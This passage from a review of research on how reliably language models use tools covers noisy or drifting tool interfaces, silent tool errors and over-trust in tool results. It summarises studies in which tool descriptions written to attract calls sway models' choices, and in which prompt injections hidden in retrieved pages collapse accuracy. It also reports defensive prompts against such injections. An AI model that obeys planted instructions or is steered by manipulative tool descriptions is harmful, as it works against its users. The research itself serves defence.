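| Heavy | 60.0% | 56.2% | 62.4% | 85.7% |
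| Union | 58.1% | 53.3% | 56.2% | 85.7% |

Meaningless tool names did not measurably lower GPT-4's score. It scored slightly higher with reversed and random names, though with only 105 requests this could be chance. Misleading names lowered its score much more. Only half of the heavy cases have shuffled tool names, and the other half change the arguments. If GPT-4 still chose the right tool in 80% of the cases with changed arguments, it must have chosen correctly in only about 40% of those with shuffled names, where the name contradicted the explanation and GPT-4 often followed the name.

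Ye and colleagues conclude that noise in tool names does more harm than noise in arguments. This is partly because of the scoring, since a model that picks the wrong tool also gets no credit for its arguments, while a garbled argument name has little effect on which tool the model picks.

When slight noise changed a tool's name to "predOict_aTge", the GPT models sometimes corrected it to "predict_age" in the call, but no tool had that name. These corrections caused 14 of GPT-4's 48 wrong choices (29%) at this noise level. Without them, GPT-4 would have scored about 84%, no lower than with clean names. An application could prevent these failures by matching an unknown name to the closest existing one.

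### The order and number of tools

*What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, July 2024) changed the list of tools shown to the model, but not the tools themselves. The tests used two sets of 200 tasks, with about five tools available per task. Shuffling the list lowered a DeepSeek model's success rate from 40.0% to 32.5% on one set and from 41.0% to 27.0% on the other, while GPT-3.5 lost only about three points.

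Adding tools to the list lowered both models' success, by 3.0 to 8.5 points when the new tools came from the same category as the right ones and by 2.5 to 9.0 points when they came from unrelated categories. The models also tended to give up less often when they had more tools. In individual cases, Huang and colleagues found that the models kept trying useless tools instead of stopping.

The smaller losses may be noise, since the models sampled their answers at random. Another model, Mixtral-8x7B, failed 20 tasks in its first run that it solved in a second or third. But five of the eight losses from longer lists were statistically significant in the study's test.

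### Sentences that attract calls

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the description alone can influence a model's choice of tool. They used requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that need a single tool, and offered each model two copies of that tool, which differed only in a number at the end of the name and an edit to one description. They then counted how often the model called each copy with the right arguments.

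The order of the two copies strongly affected which one the models called. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never called the second. The researchers therefore ran every case in both orders. The table shows the number of correct calls to the edited copy for each correct call to the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
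|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective for the purpose and recommends using it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Added translation | 1.0 | 0.9 |
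| Six edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Faghih and colleagues then tested ten models, and the assertive sentence in the first row worked on all of them. Its effect was weakest on some of the small open models. ToolACE-2-8B correctly called the edited copy in 65.1% of cases and the original in 18.9%. The reasoning model o4-mini called the edited copy in 87.2% and the original in none. Combining edits did not always strengthen the effect. With all six, o4-mini called the edited copy in only 45.4% of cases and the original in 37.8%.

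The edits didn't make the models less accurate, because both copies did the same job. GPT-4.1 completed about 80% of the requests correctly whichever edit the researchers used. The experiment shows how models choose between identical tools, where a recommendation is as good a reason as any, but not whether they would pass over a better tool. Zhou and colleagues' tests of misleading metadata suggest that they sometimes would.

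Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would solve the problem. A description doesn't have to match what the tool does, and a model that judges tools only by their descriptions can't check whether those descriptions are accurate. Faghih and colleagues propose also giving models records of how each tool has behaved in past use, collected by a trusted third party or by other agents.

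### Interface drift and its repair

Ordinary maintenance changes tools less dramatically. Developers rename fields, forget to update examples and add new tools next to old ones. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, simulated this with changes of three kinds:

- Description drift adds outdated examples that use old field names, or marketing language.
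- Schema drift renames or reorders the arguments.
- Candidate-set drift adds distractor tools with overlapping descriptions.

Researchers applied mild changes, including one distractor, to 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, in which the details needed for a call are scattered through a group conversation. They applied stronger changes, including three distractors, to 200 single requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The scoring accepted the new argument names. After the changes, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed 22 DICE-BENCH tasks and 45 Berkeley requests that it had previously solved.

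To find out which change did the damage, Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied each kind separately on DICE-BENCH.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 |
| Schema only | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 |
| One added tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 |

Nearly all of the drop in performance came from the added tool. The model completed four fewer tasks out of 300 when descriptions changed and two fewer when schemas changed, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Adding tools thus seems riskier than renaming a field, at least for this model and mild changes.

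Their repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, needs no training. A program checks whether the call names an available tool and includes the required arguments in the right structure. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the list. It then receives its faulty call, a report of the errors and a clean summary of the tool, and gets one chance to correct the call.

The repair raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the Berkeley tasks. It fixed 19 of the 22 failures caused by drift on DICE-BENCH and 33 of the 45 on the Berkeley tasks, and broke no call that had been right. Simply asking again helped by only one to two points in separate runs. The repair also fixed 22 tasks that the model had failed before any drift, so about a third of the improvement wasn't recovery from drift. It increased the amount of text by 33% on DICE-BENCH and 47% on the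 Berkeley tasks.

The repair method depends on the model naming a tool. Llama-4-Scout often left the name out even when asked again, and the method recovered only one of its 11 failures from drift. The method had little to fix in GPT-4o-mini, because the changes lowered its accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed these changes, but they also compared them with 11 real ones announced by the software companies Notion and Stripe. Six directly matched the experiment's renamed fields and revised examples, and three resembled its added tools. The other two were larger restructurings, which the experiment did not cover.

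Larger changes may be much harder for a model that has practised with one set of tools. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do chores in a simulated house. To walk to a drawer, the agent had to write `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. A mild change turned this into `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. A stronger one merged 13 tools into five, and the call became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Agents trained with one-line tool descriptions did well on the original tools but succeeded far less often after the stronger change. Agents trained with more guidance, including a list of the tools they could use at each step, adapted better. The list would also have helped them find the new tools.

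### The format of the description and the call

The same tool description can also be written in a different notation. Most systems use JSON, which marks every field with quotation marks and brackets. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) replaced it with two more compact, and therefore cheaper, notations called TOON and TRON. On one part of the Berkeley leaderboard, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% with JSON to 53% when it read the tool descriptions in TOON, but on another benchmark TOON raised the same model's accuracy by 13 points. Averaged over four benchmarks, TOON lowered accuracy by between one and nine points, depending on the model. Kutschka and Geiger suspect that models have trouble with TOON when they saw little of it in training.

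Success rates also depend on the instructions for writing a tool call. When Huang and colleagues replaced OpenAI's native interface with detailed written instructions, one version of GPT-3.5 fell from a 55% success rate to 40% and called nonexistent tools far more often. Another version lost half a percentage point. Replacing brief instructions with the detailed ones raised Llama-3-70B's success rate from 8% to 30%.

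Some of this sensitivity concerns only the form of the output. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested models on general questions without tools and found that accuracy rose and fell with the share of answers that software could read. When asked to answer in JSON, Phi-4 usually put formatting marks before the JSON, so the scoring script could read only 2.8% of its answers, and its accuracy was 0.7%. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) found that some apparent losses on the Berkeley leaderboard disappeared when the researchers converted all calls to a standard form before scoring.

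Software can also force a model's output to fit the schema during generation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tried this on version 4 of the leaderboard. The share of Qwen3-8B's calls with a valid format rose by 15.5 points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5 points. The restriction changed nothing for the Llama and Mistral models, which already wrote valid calls.

Version 4 of the leaderboard also tests format sensitivity, according to *BFCL-v4*, EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark. However, the guide's formula for the overall score gives this test no weight, so a model can rank high on the leaderboard even if a new format would cause many of its calls to fail.

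### Updates to real tools

Many developers now offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs. The programs that provide the tools, called MCP servers, change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%. It also tested a separate group of remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in three months.

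Old versions of servers often no longer run, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the code of 123 servers to imitate real updates. For example, a tool that finds train tickets gained an optional minimum price and a longer explanation of how to name a station. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks that each required several tools. On the updated servers, GPT-5.4 completed 13.7% less and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 14.4% less. Adding or modifying tools lowered performance the most, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. This agrees with the finding that added tools matter most under interface drift.

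The declines don't measure the effect of names and descriptions alone, because some of the updates replaced tools or changed what the tools do. The comparison also favors the older versions, because the researchers wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that the original tools could solve.

### What can automatic checks catch?

One counterargument is that faults in a tool's interface are easier to detect than a misread question. The software can immediately reject a call that uses an old argument name, whereas a model that misunderstands what the user wants may write a valid call for the wrong thing.

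Chattopadhyay and colleagues' results support this. Of the 67 failures that drift caused in Qwen3.5-9B, the validator could detect 65, because the calls were invalid or incomplete. The model also failed 102 tasks both before and after the drift, and by subtraction the validator could detect only 71 of those, or 70%. Some of the other 31 may be correct calls that the strict scoring marked as wrong. Of the 13 failures of other models that the researchers inspected, 11 were due to details such as "the office" instead of "Office". Even so, the errors from drift were clearly easier to detect.

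A fixed tool can also reveal a change in its surroundings. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a case in which code that a model wrote from scratch silently adapted to an inconsistency. A fixed tool raised the same error each time, which helped the developers locate the problem.

A schema check does not detect a well-formed call to the wrong tool, or a change to the program behind a tool that leaves the schema the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) examines what happens if a server updates after the model has written a call but before the call runs, for example while a person is approving it. The call still fits the schema, but it may now send data to a different destination or modify something it would not have changed before.

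An update can pass a check for compatibility with old calls and still give an agent more power. *SchemaCaps* (2026) looked at 580 updates to tools on real MCP servers that kept every old call valid, and found that at least 76 of them gave an agent more power. One server, for instance, added arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. Most of the cases came from two servers, so the study doesn't show how common such updates are.

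Version numbers would help developers decide when to test again. Developers could compare the old and new descriptions and rerun their tests before accepting an update, whereas they can't test in advance on questions that users have yet to ask. But the MCP registry, a public directory of servers, doesn't currently record versions of tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that 40.6% of servers with several versions had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier, even in the information the registry does track. An application that relies on someone else's server may therefore start using a different tool without notice to its developer.

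## Do models notice when a tool returns something wrong or hostile?

Models usually notice when a tool fails with an error message, but they often accept a wrong result that looks normal. A small model that had already answered correctly dropped its answer more than 80% of the time when a tool contradicted it. Warning models that tools can be wrong helps, but it also makes some of them distrust correct results.

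Four different problems can lead to the same fluent wrong answer. In the example of the weather in San Francisco, they would look like this:

- Missing tool: the application offers no weather tool, and the model has to recognise that it can't find out.
- Correct result that is hard to read: the service returns temperatures for every hour of the next ten days, and the model has to find the right one.
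- Silent error: the service returns yesterday's 22 °C instead of today's 15 °C, in the right format and without an error message.
- Planted text: the model searches the web, and a page it reads contains instructions that a stranger wrote for it.

### When a tool or a detail is missing

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-TaLMs, a set of 1,749 requests that use 906 real tools. In 575 requests, the model has everything it needs. In another 599, the researchers removed a detail, so that "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" In the remaining 575, they removed a necessary tool, such as one that checks flights. They also asked each model whether it had the tools or information it needed, and counted "no" and "I don't know" as noticing the problem.

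| Model | Missing tool: noticed / solved anyway | Missing detail: noticed / solved anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% / 25% | 42% / 31% |
| GPT-4o | 6% / 28% | 18% / 36% |
| Qwen-72B | 3% / 15% | 8% / 40% |
| Llama 70B | 36% / 7% | 19% / 29% |
| Llama 405B | 2% / 24% | 11% / 25% |

Claude noticed missing tools far more often than GPT-4o but solved slightly fewer of the tasks. This is not surprising, because noticing that a tool is missing doesn't replace it. The user still benefits by learning that the answer may be unreliable, but the score for solved tasks doesn't measure that benefit.

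Some of the "yes" answers were also reasonable, because 261 of the removed tools did jobs that a person could easily do, such as telling a joke, and a language model can do many of these too. On the other 314 requests, Claude detected the missing tool 85% of the time and GPT-4o 9%. GPT-4o also answered that it had everything it needed for all the complete requests, so it seems to have answered "yes" almost regardless of whether a tool was missing.

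Treviño and colleagues then let the models ask a person for help. When a detail was missing, the success rate rose from 36% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 61% for Claude. It did not change for either model when a tool was missing. These models are old, but newer ones sometimes make a related mistake, calling an irrelevant tool when none fits the request.

### Correct results in an awkward form

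A model can also fail after a tool has worked correctly. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested 15 models on finding answers in tool results written in JSON. The task was difficult even for leading models. Performance differed by 3% to 50% depending on how the models processed the results. The best processing method depended on the size and type of the result and on how much reasoning the question required.

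In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared this problem with four others. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks in which something goes wrong with the tools but a model can still reach the right answer, for example by retrying or checking another source.

| What goes wrong | GPT-5.4 | Range across twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| The result is right but has extra fields, units or a different format | 73% | 33–75% |
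| The tool no longer matches its description | 52% | 29–52% |
| The tool times out or crashes | 36% | 18–46% |
| Several sources are incomplete or disagree | 35% | 14–46% |
| Software drops or changes part of the call on its way to the tool | 28% | 13–35% |

Every model did best when only the form of the result changed and worst when the software altered the model's call. In the second case, the model may have written a correct call and received a normal-looking answer to a different one. The best model overall, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51% of the tasks.

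These scores don't show how much accuracy each model lost, since it might have failed some of the tasks with reliable tools too. Hints about what had gone wrong turned many failed attempts into successes, while more time to reason helped less. This suggests the models could often fix a problem once they knew what it was.

### A calculator that gives wrong answers

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) studied silent errors by giving five models 300 arithmetic problems along with calculator results they had deliberately made wrong. For (2 + 3) × 5, the result might be 21, 205 or −25. Accuracy was as much as 47% lower with the broken calculator than the models' best results without a tool. The models often copied the wrong number and made up reasoning to support it.

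The researchers then warned the model that the tool could be wrong and told it to check the output. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 23% to 53% when it answered without reasoning first. Models did even better when they only had to judge whether a result was right. On an even mix of right and wrong results, and without a warning, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly and GPT-3.5 79%.

However, models detected errors most easily on problems they could solve themselves. They were much less likely to reject a wrong result when the correct answer was above a million, which is when a calculator is most useful. The larger models still detected most errors on problems they had failed to solve alone, so detecting an error doesn't always require knowing the answer.

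Errors in real tools can be harder to detect than a wrong sign. *RITE* (2026), a test for online shopping agents, includes outdated results and results for a similar but wrong item. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, points out that the fault may lie anywhere between the model and the tool, including the software that connects them. Testing the tool alone may therefore miss the error.

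### Silent errors in longer tasks

Current models also struggle with silent errors when a task takes several steps. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks such as finding a share price and converting it to euros. The researchers ran each task with working tools and with four kinds of failure. A tool returned either an error message or a silent error, such as a negative number of items in stock, and did so either once or every time.

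They also tested two prompts. One did not mention failures, and the other warned that tools might fail and instructed the model to check whether results made sense and to stop and report the problem if it could find no way to continue. The table shows the share of tasks completed without and with this warning.

| Model | Working tools | One error message: without / with warning | One silent error: without / with warning | Repeated silent error: without / with warning |
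|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% / 75.5% | 5.8% / 27.8% | 6.0% / 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% / 65.3% | 6.8% / 43.3% | 9.0% / 34.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% / 66.3% | 8.0% / 14.8% | 8.5% / 17.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% / 44.3% | 9.5% / 9.3% | 7.3% / 9.0% |

With a warning, Claude recovered almost completely from a single error message, but a single silent error still lowered its score by almost 50 points. Across all nine models, warned agents recovered from 81% of single failures that came with an error message and, by subtraction, from about 28% of single silent ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) also found silent failures the hardest to handle.

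A model with a low score here may still have noticed the error. Both prompts forbade it to replace a tool's result with its own knowledge, so it could only retry, use another tool or stop. The prompt without a warning told it to complete every part of the task and never mentioned stopping, so a model might have recognised an impossible number and continued anyway. The warning also changed two things at once, because it told the model that tools could fail and what to do if they did.

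*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that checks tool results before the model reads them. When a result breaks a rule, the program attaches a note that explains the problem and lists tools the model could use instead. On ToolMaze, such notes raised the success rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026).

The checker did less well with faults copied from real incidents. It detected about 46% of them, including 25 of 30 in structured values such as numbers but only six of 27 in plausible text. It did not help the models complete more tasks. It flagged only 0.8% of 53,078 responses recorded from ordinary use of public tools, and some of those flags were for real faults, such as hidden error messages.

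The same experiment showed that success rates can hide silent errors. A wrong value carried over into later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could track it. About two-thirds of the runs with a carried-over error still counted as successes.

### Do models trust tools too much?

To measure how much a model trusts a tool, researchers need to know what the model would have answered without it. *MemToC* asked five small models 542 factual questions, then asked them again with a tool result that the researchers had made right or wrong. The table shows the results for the four models trained to follow instructions.

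| Model | Kept its right answer when the tool was wrong | Followed the tool when only the tool was right | Repeated the tool's answer when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |

The models followed the tool in most cases, whether or not it was right. Two people read 120 answers in which a model had received a wrong result and found no mention of the disagreement between that result and the model's own answer. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, kept its right answer in 21% of cases, only slightly more often than the best small model.

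Much of this trust came from how the result was presented. When the same wrong value appeared in a retrieved passage instead of a tool's output, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 35 points less often and Llama-3.1-8B 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, found that larger models had more similar error rates whether the tool or memory was right. They asked seven models to answer test questions once from memory and once with tools. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of questions. The tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, the answer from memory on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%. When GPT-4o then had to choose, it was wrong about 42% of the time, both when only the tool was right and when only memory was right. For the four largest models, these rates ranged from 36%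 to 44%.

The two studies may disagree because their designs differ. Cheng, Pan and Amiri showed the model both answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. In *MemToC*, the model saw only the tool's result and would have had to recall its own answer to notice a conflict. A wrong answer with tools can also begin with the model's own mistake. QwQ-32B's answers from memory and with tools disagreed on 75.4% of questions. Only the answer from memory was right six times as often as only the answer with tools, possibly because the model used the tools badly.

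*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests the opposite error, in which a model ignores a result it should use. In 750 tasks from fields such as finance and medicine, the tool returns an invented value, such as a share price, that contradicts what a model would probably remember. Calling the tool and then ignoring its result was rare for 17 of the 19 models, at 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. These models much more often failed to call the tool at all, in 12% to 29% of tasks. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, ignored the result in 11% and 30% of tasks.

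A model that believed every tool result would do well on Soni's tasks but would never keep a right answer when a tool returned a wrong one. In both tests the tool result contradicts the model's memory, but Soni counts following it as correct. That makes sense for share prices, which change every day, but less sense for a historical date. To show that a model trusts tools the right amount, a test has to include cases where the model should follow the tool and cases where it should keep its own answer.

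### When a contradiction corrects the model

Tool results can also reveal a model's mistakes. A crash shows that the model's code was wrong, and a document may contradict a false memory. In *MemToC*, when the model was wrong and the tool was right, the model switched to the tool's answer in 86% to 93% of cases.

We can combine this benefit with the harm from wrong results. Let m be the share of questions the model answers correctly from memory, and r the share of tool results that are right. Let f be how often the model follows the tool when only the tool is right, and k how often it keeps its own answer when only that answer is right. If the model answers correctly whenever both are right, and wrongly whenever both are wrong, then

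accuracy with the tool = r × [m + (1 − m) × f] + (1 − r) × m × k

Llama-3.1-8B knew about 30% of the answers, with f = 0.93 and k = 0.17. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, its accuracy would be about 86%, and the tool would help as long as more than about 28% of its results were right. Trusting the tool therefore makes sense for this model, even though it usually accepts wrong results.

The ability to resist wrong tool results matters much more for a model that is more accurate without tools, because those results can replace more correct answers. If such a model answered 90% of questions correctly on its own and accepted tool results as readily as a less accurate model, the tool would have to be right about 89% of the time to avoid lowering its accuracy.

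The formula also shows that a warning can lower accuracy. Warning Llama-3.1-8B that the tool might be unreliable raised k by 13 points but lowered f by seven. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall from about 86% to 82%. The warning would help only if the tool were wrong more than half the time. The warning worked well with the broken calculator because every result was wrong.

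A second prompt, which asked Llama to decide which source was more likely to be right, raised k by 32 points and lowered f by nine. This is a better trade-off, but by the same formula it would still lower accuracy unless at least about 40% of the tool's results were wrong. Both prompts also made Llama decline to answer less often, by more than 50 points, when the tool returned an explicit error.

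Training made Gemma-2-9B 17.0 points better at keeping right answers and 5.6 points better at following correct results. The same training made Mistral-7B 41.8 points better at keeping right answers but 27.6 points worse at following correct results, so it had mostly learned to disregard the tool.

### Text planted by strangers

The formula treats wrong results as accidents that occur at some average rate. But an outsider who wants to mislead a model can choose when to interfere and what the model reads. In a prompt injection, the outsider hides instructions in content that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email.

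While answering, a model without tools normally receives text only from the developer and the user. A stranger's text reaches it only if one of them includes it, for example by pasting in an email. A search tool adds pages that neither has read. These pages reach the model as text, just as the user's request does, so it has to work out which instructions to follow.

Prompt injection is the worst case of a changed input. The user's question stays the same, but an outsider adds text designed to do as much harm as possible. A model's average accuracy over typos or paraphrases is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist such an attack. Worst-case accuracy, the lowest score under any of the attacks tested, is a better measure.

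Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025), in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, gave GPT-4o ten reference texts for each question in Natural Questions. The model answered 60% of the questions correctly. When one of the ten texts contained a prompt injection, accuracy fell to as low as 3%, although the other nine were intact.

Their defence is a prompt with a few worked examples in which the model cross-checks the references before it answers. With these examples, GPT-4o answered 50% correctly under attack, recovering 47 of the 57 points it had lost. *Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs* (Wang, 2025) reports averages for a wide range of models, under attacks that include false information as well as prompt injection.

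| Average effect of the defensive prompt | Natural Questions | RealTime QA |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy | +27.5 points | +19.9 points |
| Success rate of the most effective attack | −29.9 points | −24.7 points |

In most cases, the prompt did not lower accuracy when all the references were sound. The warnings in *MemToC* lowered accuracy more, perhaps because those models had only one tool result and nothing to compare it with. Cross-checking needs a second source, so this defence may do little for an agent that reads a single email or web page.

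These results are from 2025 and include models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how often prompt injections succeed against models from late 2026. An attacker who knew about the defensive prompt might also find a way around it. The tests measure only wrong answers, but a model that can send messages or delete files could carry out a planted instruction before anyone reads its answer.

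## Do training, design or stronger models remove the fragility?

Training the model, changing the interface and switching to a stronger model have each helped in experiments, but none has made tool use fully robust. For instance, training a small model on disturbed tool calls closed about a quarter of the gap for misleading metadata. The strongest agents tested recover well from ordinary tool failures but can still fail when someone rewords a task.

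### Training on disturbed tool calls

Robots trained in a simulator often fail in the real world, where conditions such as friction differ. Engineers therefore vary these conditions at random during training, a method called domain randomization. Zhou and colleagues tried the same idea with tool calls, starting from ToolRL, an existing recipe for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. ToolRL gives the model 4,000 ordinary examples and scores its responses on whether they call the right tool with the right arguments.

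Their version, ToolRL-DR, uses the same code and settings but replaces the ordinary examples with disturbed ones. These cover 16 of the 22 disturbances in their benchmark, including typos, duplicate tools and misleading costs. The other six are execution errors, which were left out because they appear only after a call and so don't fit into a fixed example. The table shows the accuracy of the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after several kinds of training.

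| Further training | Accuracy, undisturbed | Drop from misleading metadata, in points | Drop from execution errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Imitating correct calls | 59.8% | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary examples | 63.8% | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, half disturbed | 65.8% | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, all disturbed | 64.3% | 33.1 | 23.1 |

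Training on disturbed examples gave almost the same accuracy on undisturbed requests as ordinary reinforcement learning. The drop in accuracy was 26% smaller with misleading metadata and 27% smaller with execution errors, although this training included no execution errors. Zhou and colleagues think the model became more persistent. In the 1,194 tests with an execution error, the number with no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while the number with a wrong second call rose only from 428 to about 462.

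For execution errors, the model's drop after ToolRL-DR was almost the same as the 23.7 points before any of this training (first row of the table). Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model worse at recovering, and the disturbed examples mostly undid that. Imitating correct calls did far more damage. The model trained this way succeeded only about 2% of the time after an execution error, perhaps because its examples contained no errors. The benchmark also gives credit for retrying after rejected credentials, so some of the extra persistence may be of little use in practice.

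The gain on misleading metadata may also partly reflect the benchmark's design, because training and testing used the same kinds of disturbance. In two of them, only an abbreviated copy of a tool counts as correct, so a model could raise its score by learning to prefer the copy, without getting better at comparing tools. Zhou and colleagues therefore also trained a model only on disturbed text and competing tools. It passed 23.0% of the metadata tests, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training and 30.3% when training included misleading metadata. So a little over a third of the gain came from practice with other disturbances, but even the best of these models failed more than two-thirds of the tests.

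### Training when to call

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, trained models to decide whether to call a tool. Their test offers four responses to each request: call a tool, ask for a missing detail, say that the tools can't help, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong because the researchers kept only requests that need a tool. They also made the unsuitable tools hard to recognise. For example, a model with access to student records might receive a question about grades that its tools can't answer.

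They compared two ways of training. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the right response. Preference training uses a right and a wrong response to the same request and trains the model to favour the right one. To keep models from calling tools too rarely, half of the preference data paired correct calls with calls that had errors, such as a wrong or missing argument.

| Model and training | Right response on When2Call | Chose a call when no tool was available | Correct calls on the Berkeley leaderboard |
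|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool training | 47.8% | 16% | 57.9% |
| 4B, fine-tuning on When2Call | 67.8% | 4.3% | 51.7% |
| 4B, preference training | 69.1% | 1.9% | 54.0% |
| 8B, ordinary tool training | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% |
| 8B, fine-tuning on When2Call | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, preference training | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% |

Fine-tuning made both models better at withholding tool calls but worse at making ordinary ones. Preference training avoided this trade-off for the larger model and reduced it for the smaller one. The improvement also carried over to the Berkeley leaderboard's test with irrelevant tools, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 77.4%. This result is stronger evidence than the When2Call scores because the researchers generated When2Call's training and test questions in the same way.

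These scores are based on the probabilities a model assigns to four prepared responses. When GPT-4-Turbo judged responses the models wrote themselves, the 4B model with preference training did even better, with an F1 score of 64.3 instead of 51.0. This F1 score gives each type of response equal weight.

The experiment did not test reworded requests, so we don't know whether this training would stop models from skipping calls under some wordings. The training also doesn't teach a model when it can answer without a tool, because Ross and colleagues removed questions of that kind, including arithmetic. A model trained only on When2Call might therefore learn not to use the wrong tool but still call the right one when it doesn't need to.

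### Choosing tools in plain words

Changing the interface can improve tool use without retraining the model. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaces the usual JSON call with a short list in ordinary English. One model reads the user's message and a description of each tool. It writes its reasoning, then lists every tool with YES or NO beside it. If a customer asks about an old order and wants to speak to a person, the model should write YES beside "Past Purchases" and "Talk to a Human" and NO beside "Website Information". A script runs the chosen tools, and a second model can write the reply.

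The researchers tested ten models on 16 messages to a music venue and 16 to a mental health service, running each message five times. They then had GPT-5-nano reword the instructions and tool descriptions, but not the users' messages. A response counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

| Interface | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
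| Structured calls | 68.4% | 69.9% | +1.5 |
| Plain words | 89.6% | 85.3% | −4.3 |
| Advantage of plain words, in points | 21.2 | 15.4 | −5.8 |

The plain-word method lost accuracy after the rewording and the other method did not, so the plain-word method was less robust by this measure. It was still 15.4 points more accurate than the other method after the rewording. Each scenario had only one reworded version, so another rewording might have given a different result.

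Variance also fell, from 0.0318 to 0.0134 with the reworded prompts. Every model except GPT-5 became steadier, but the overall drop is a poor measure of how much, because most of the variance with structured calls probably came from differences in average accuracy between models. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout averaged 40% and 38%, while GPT-5 averaged 86%. By a rough calculation, such differences explain about two-thirds of that variance.

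Johnson and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose partly because the model no longer has to choose tools, write valid JSON and compose a reply at the same time, and partly because it has to consider every tool in order to write each name. The experiment changed all of this at once and added an explicit reasoning step, so we can't tell how much the plain wording itself helped. Reasoning in words before the next call also improved accuracy in the experiments with G-STEP, which kept the structured calls.

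None of the tools took arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether models could supply them correctly, a step that caused many failures elsewhere. Each message was also a single request, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works in longer conversations. Gains were largest for models that were poor at structured calls. Kimi K2 gained 50 points and GPT-5 only about six, so developers using the strongest models may have less reason to switch. Native interfaces also had mixed results, making calls almost perfectly consistent for some models and tasks but not for others.

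### How reliable are stronger agents?

A larger model is not necessarily more robust. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool, a model trained to use tools, was more accurate on undisturbed requests than the 8-billion version (77.9% versus 71.4%). But its accuracy fell more with execution errors (39.6 points versus 29.6) and with misleading metadata (50.9 versus 42.9). Stronger models may also gain less from a tool, as the strongest ones did when using code for university mathematics.

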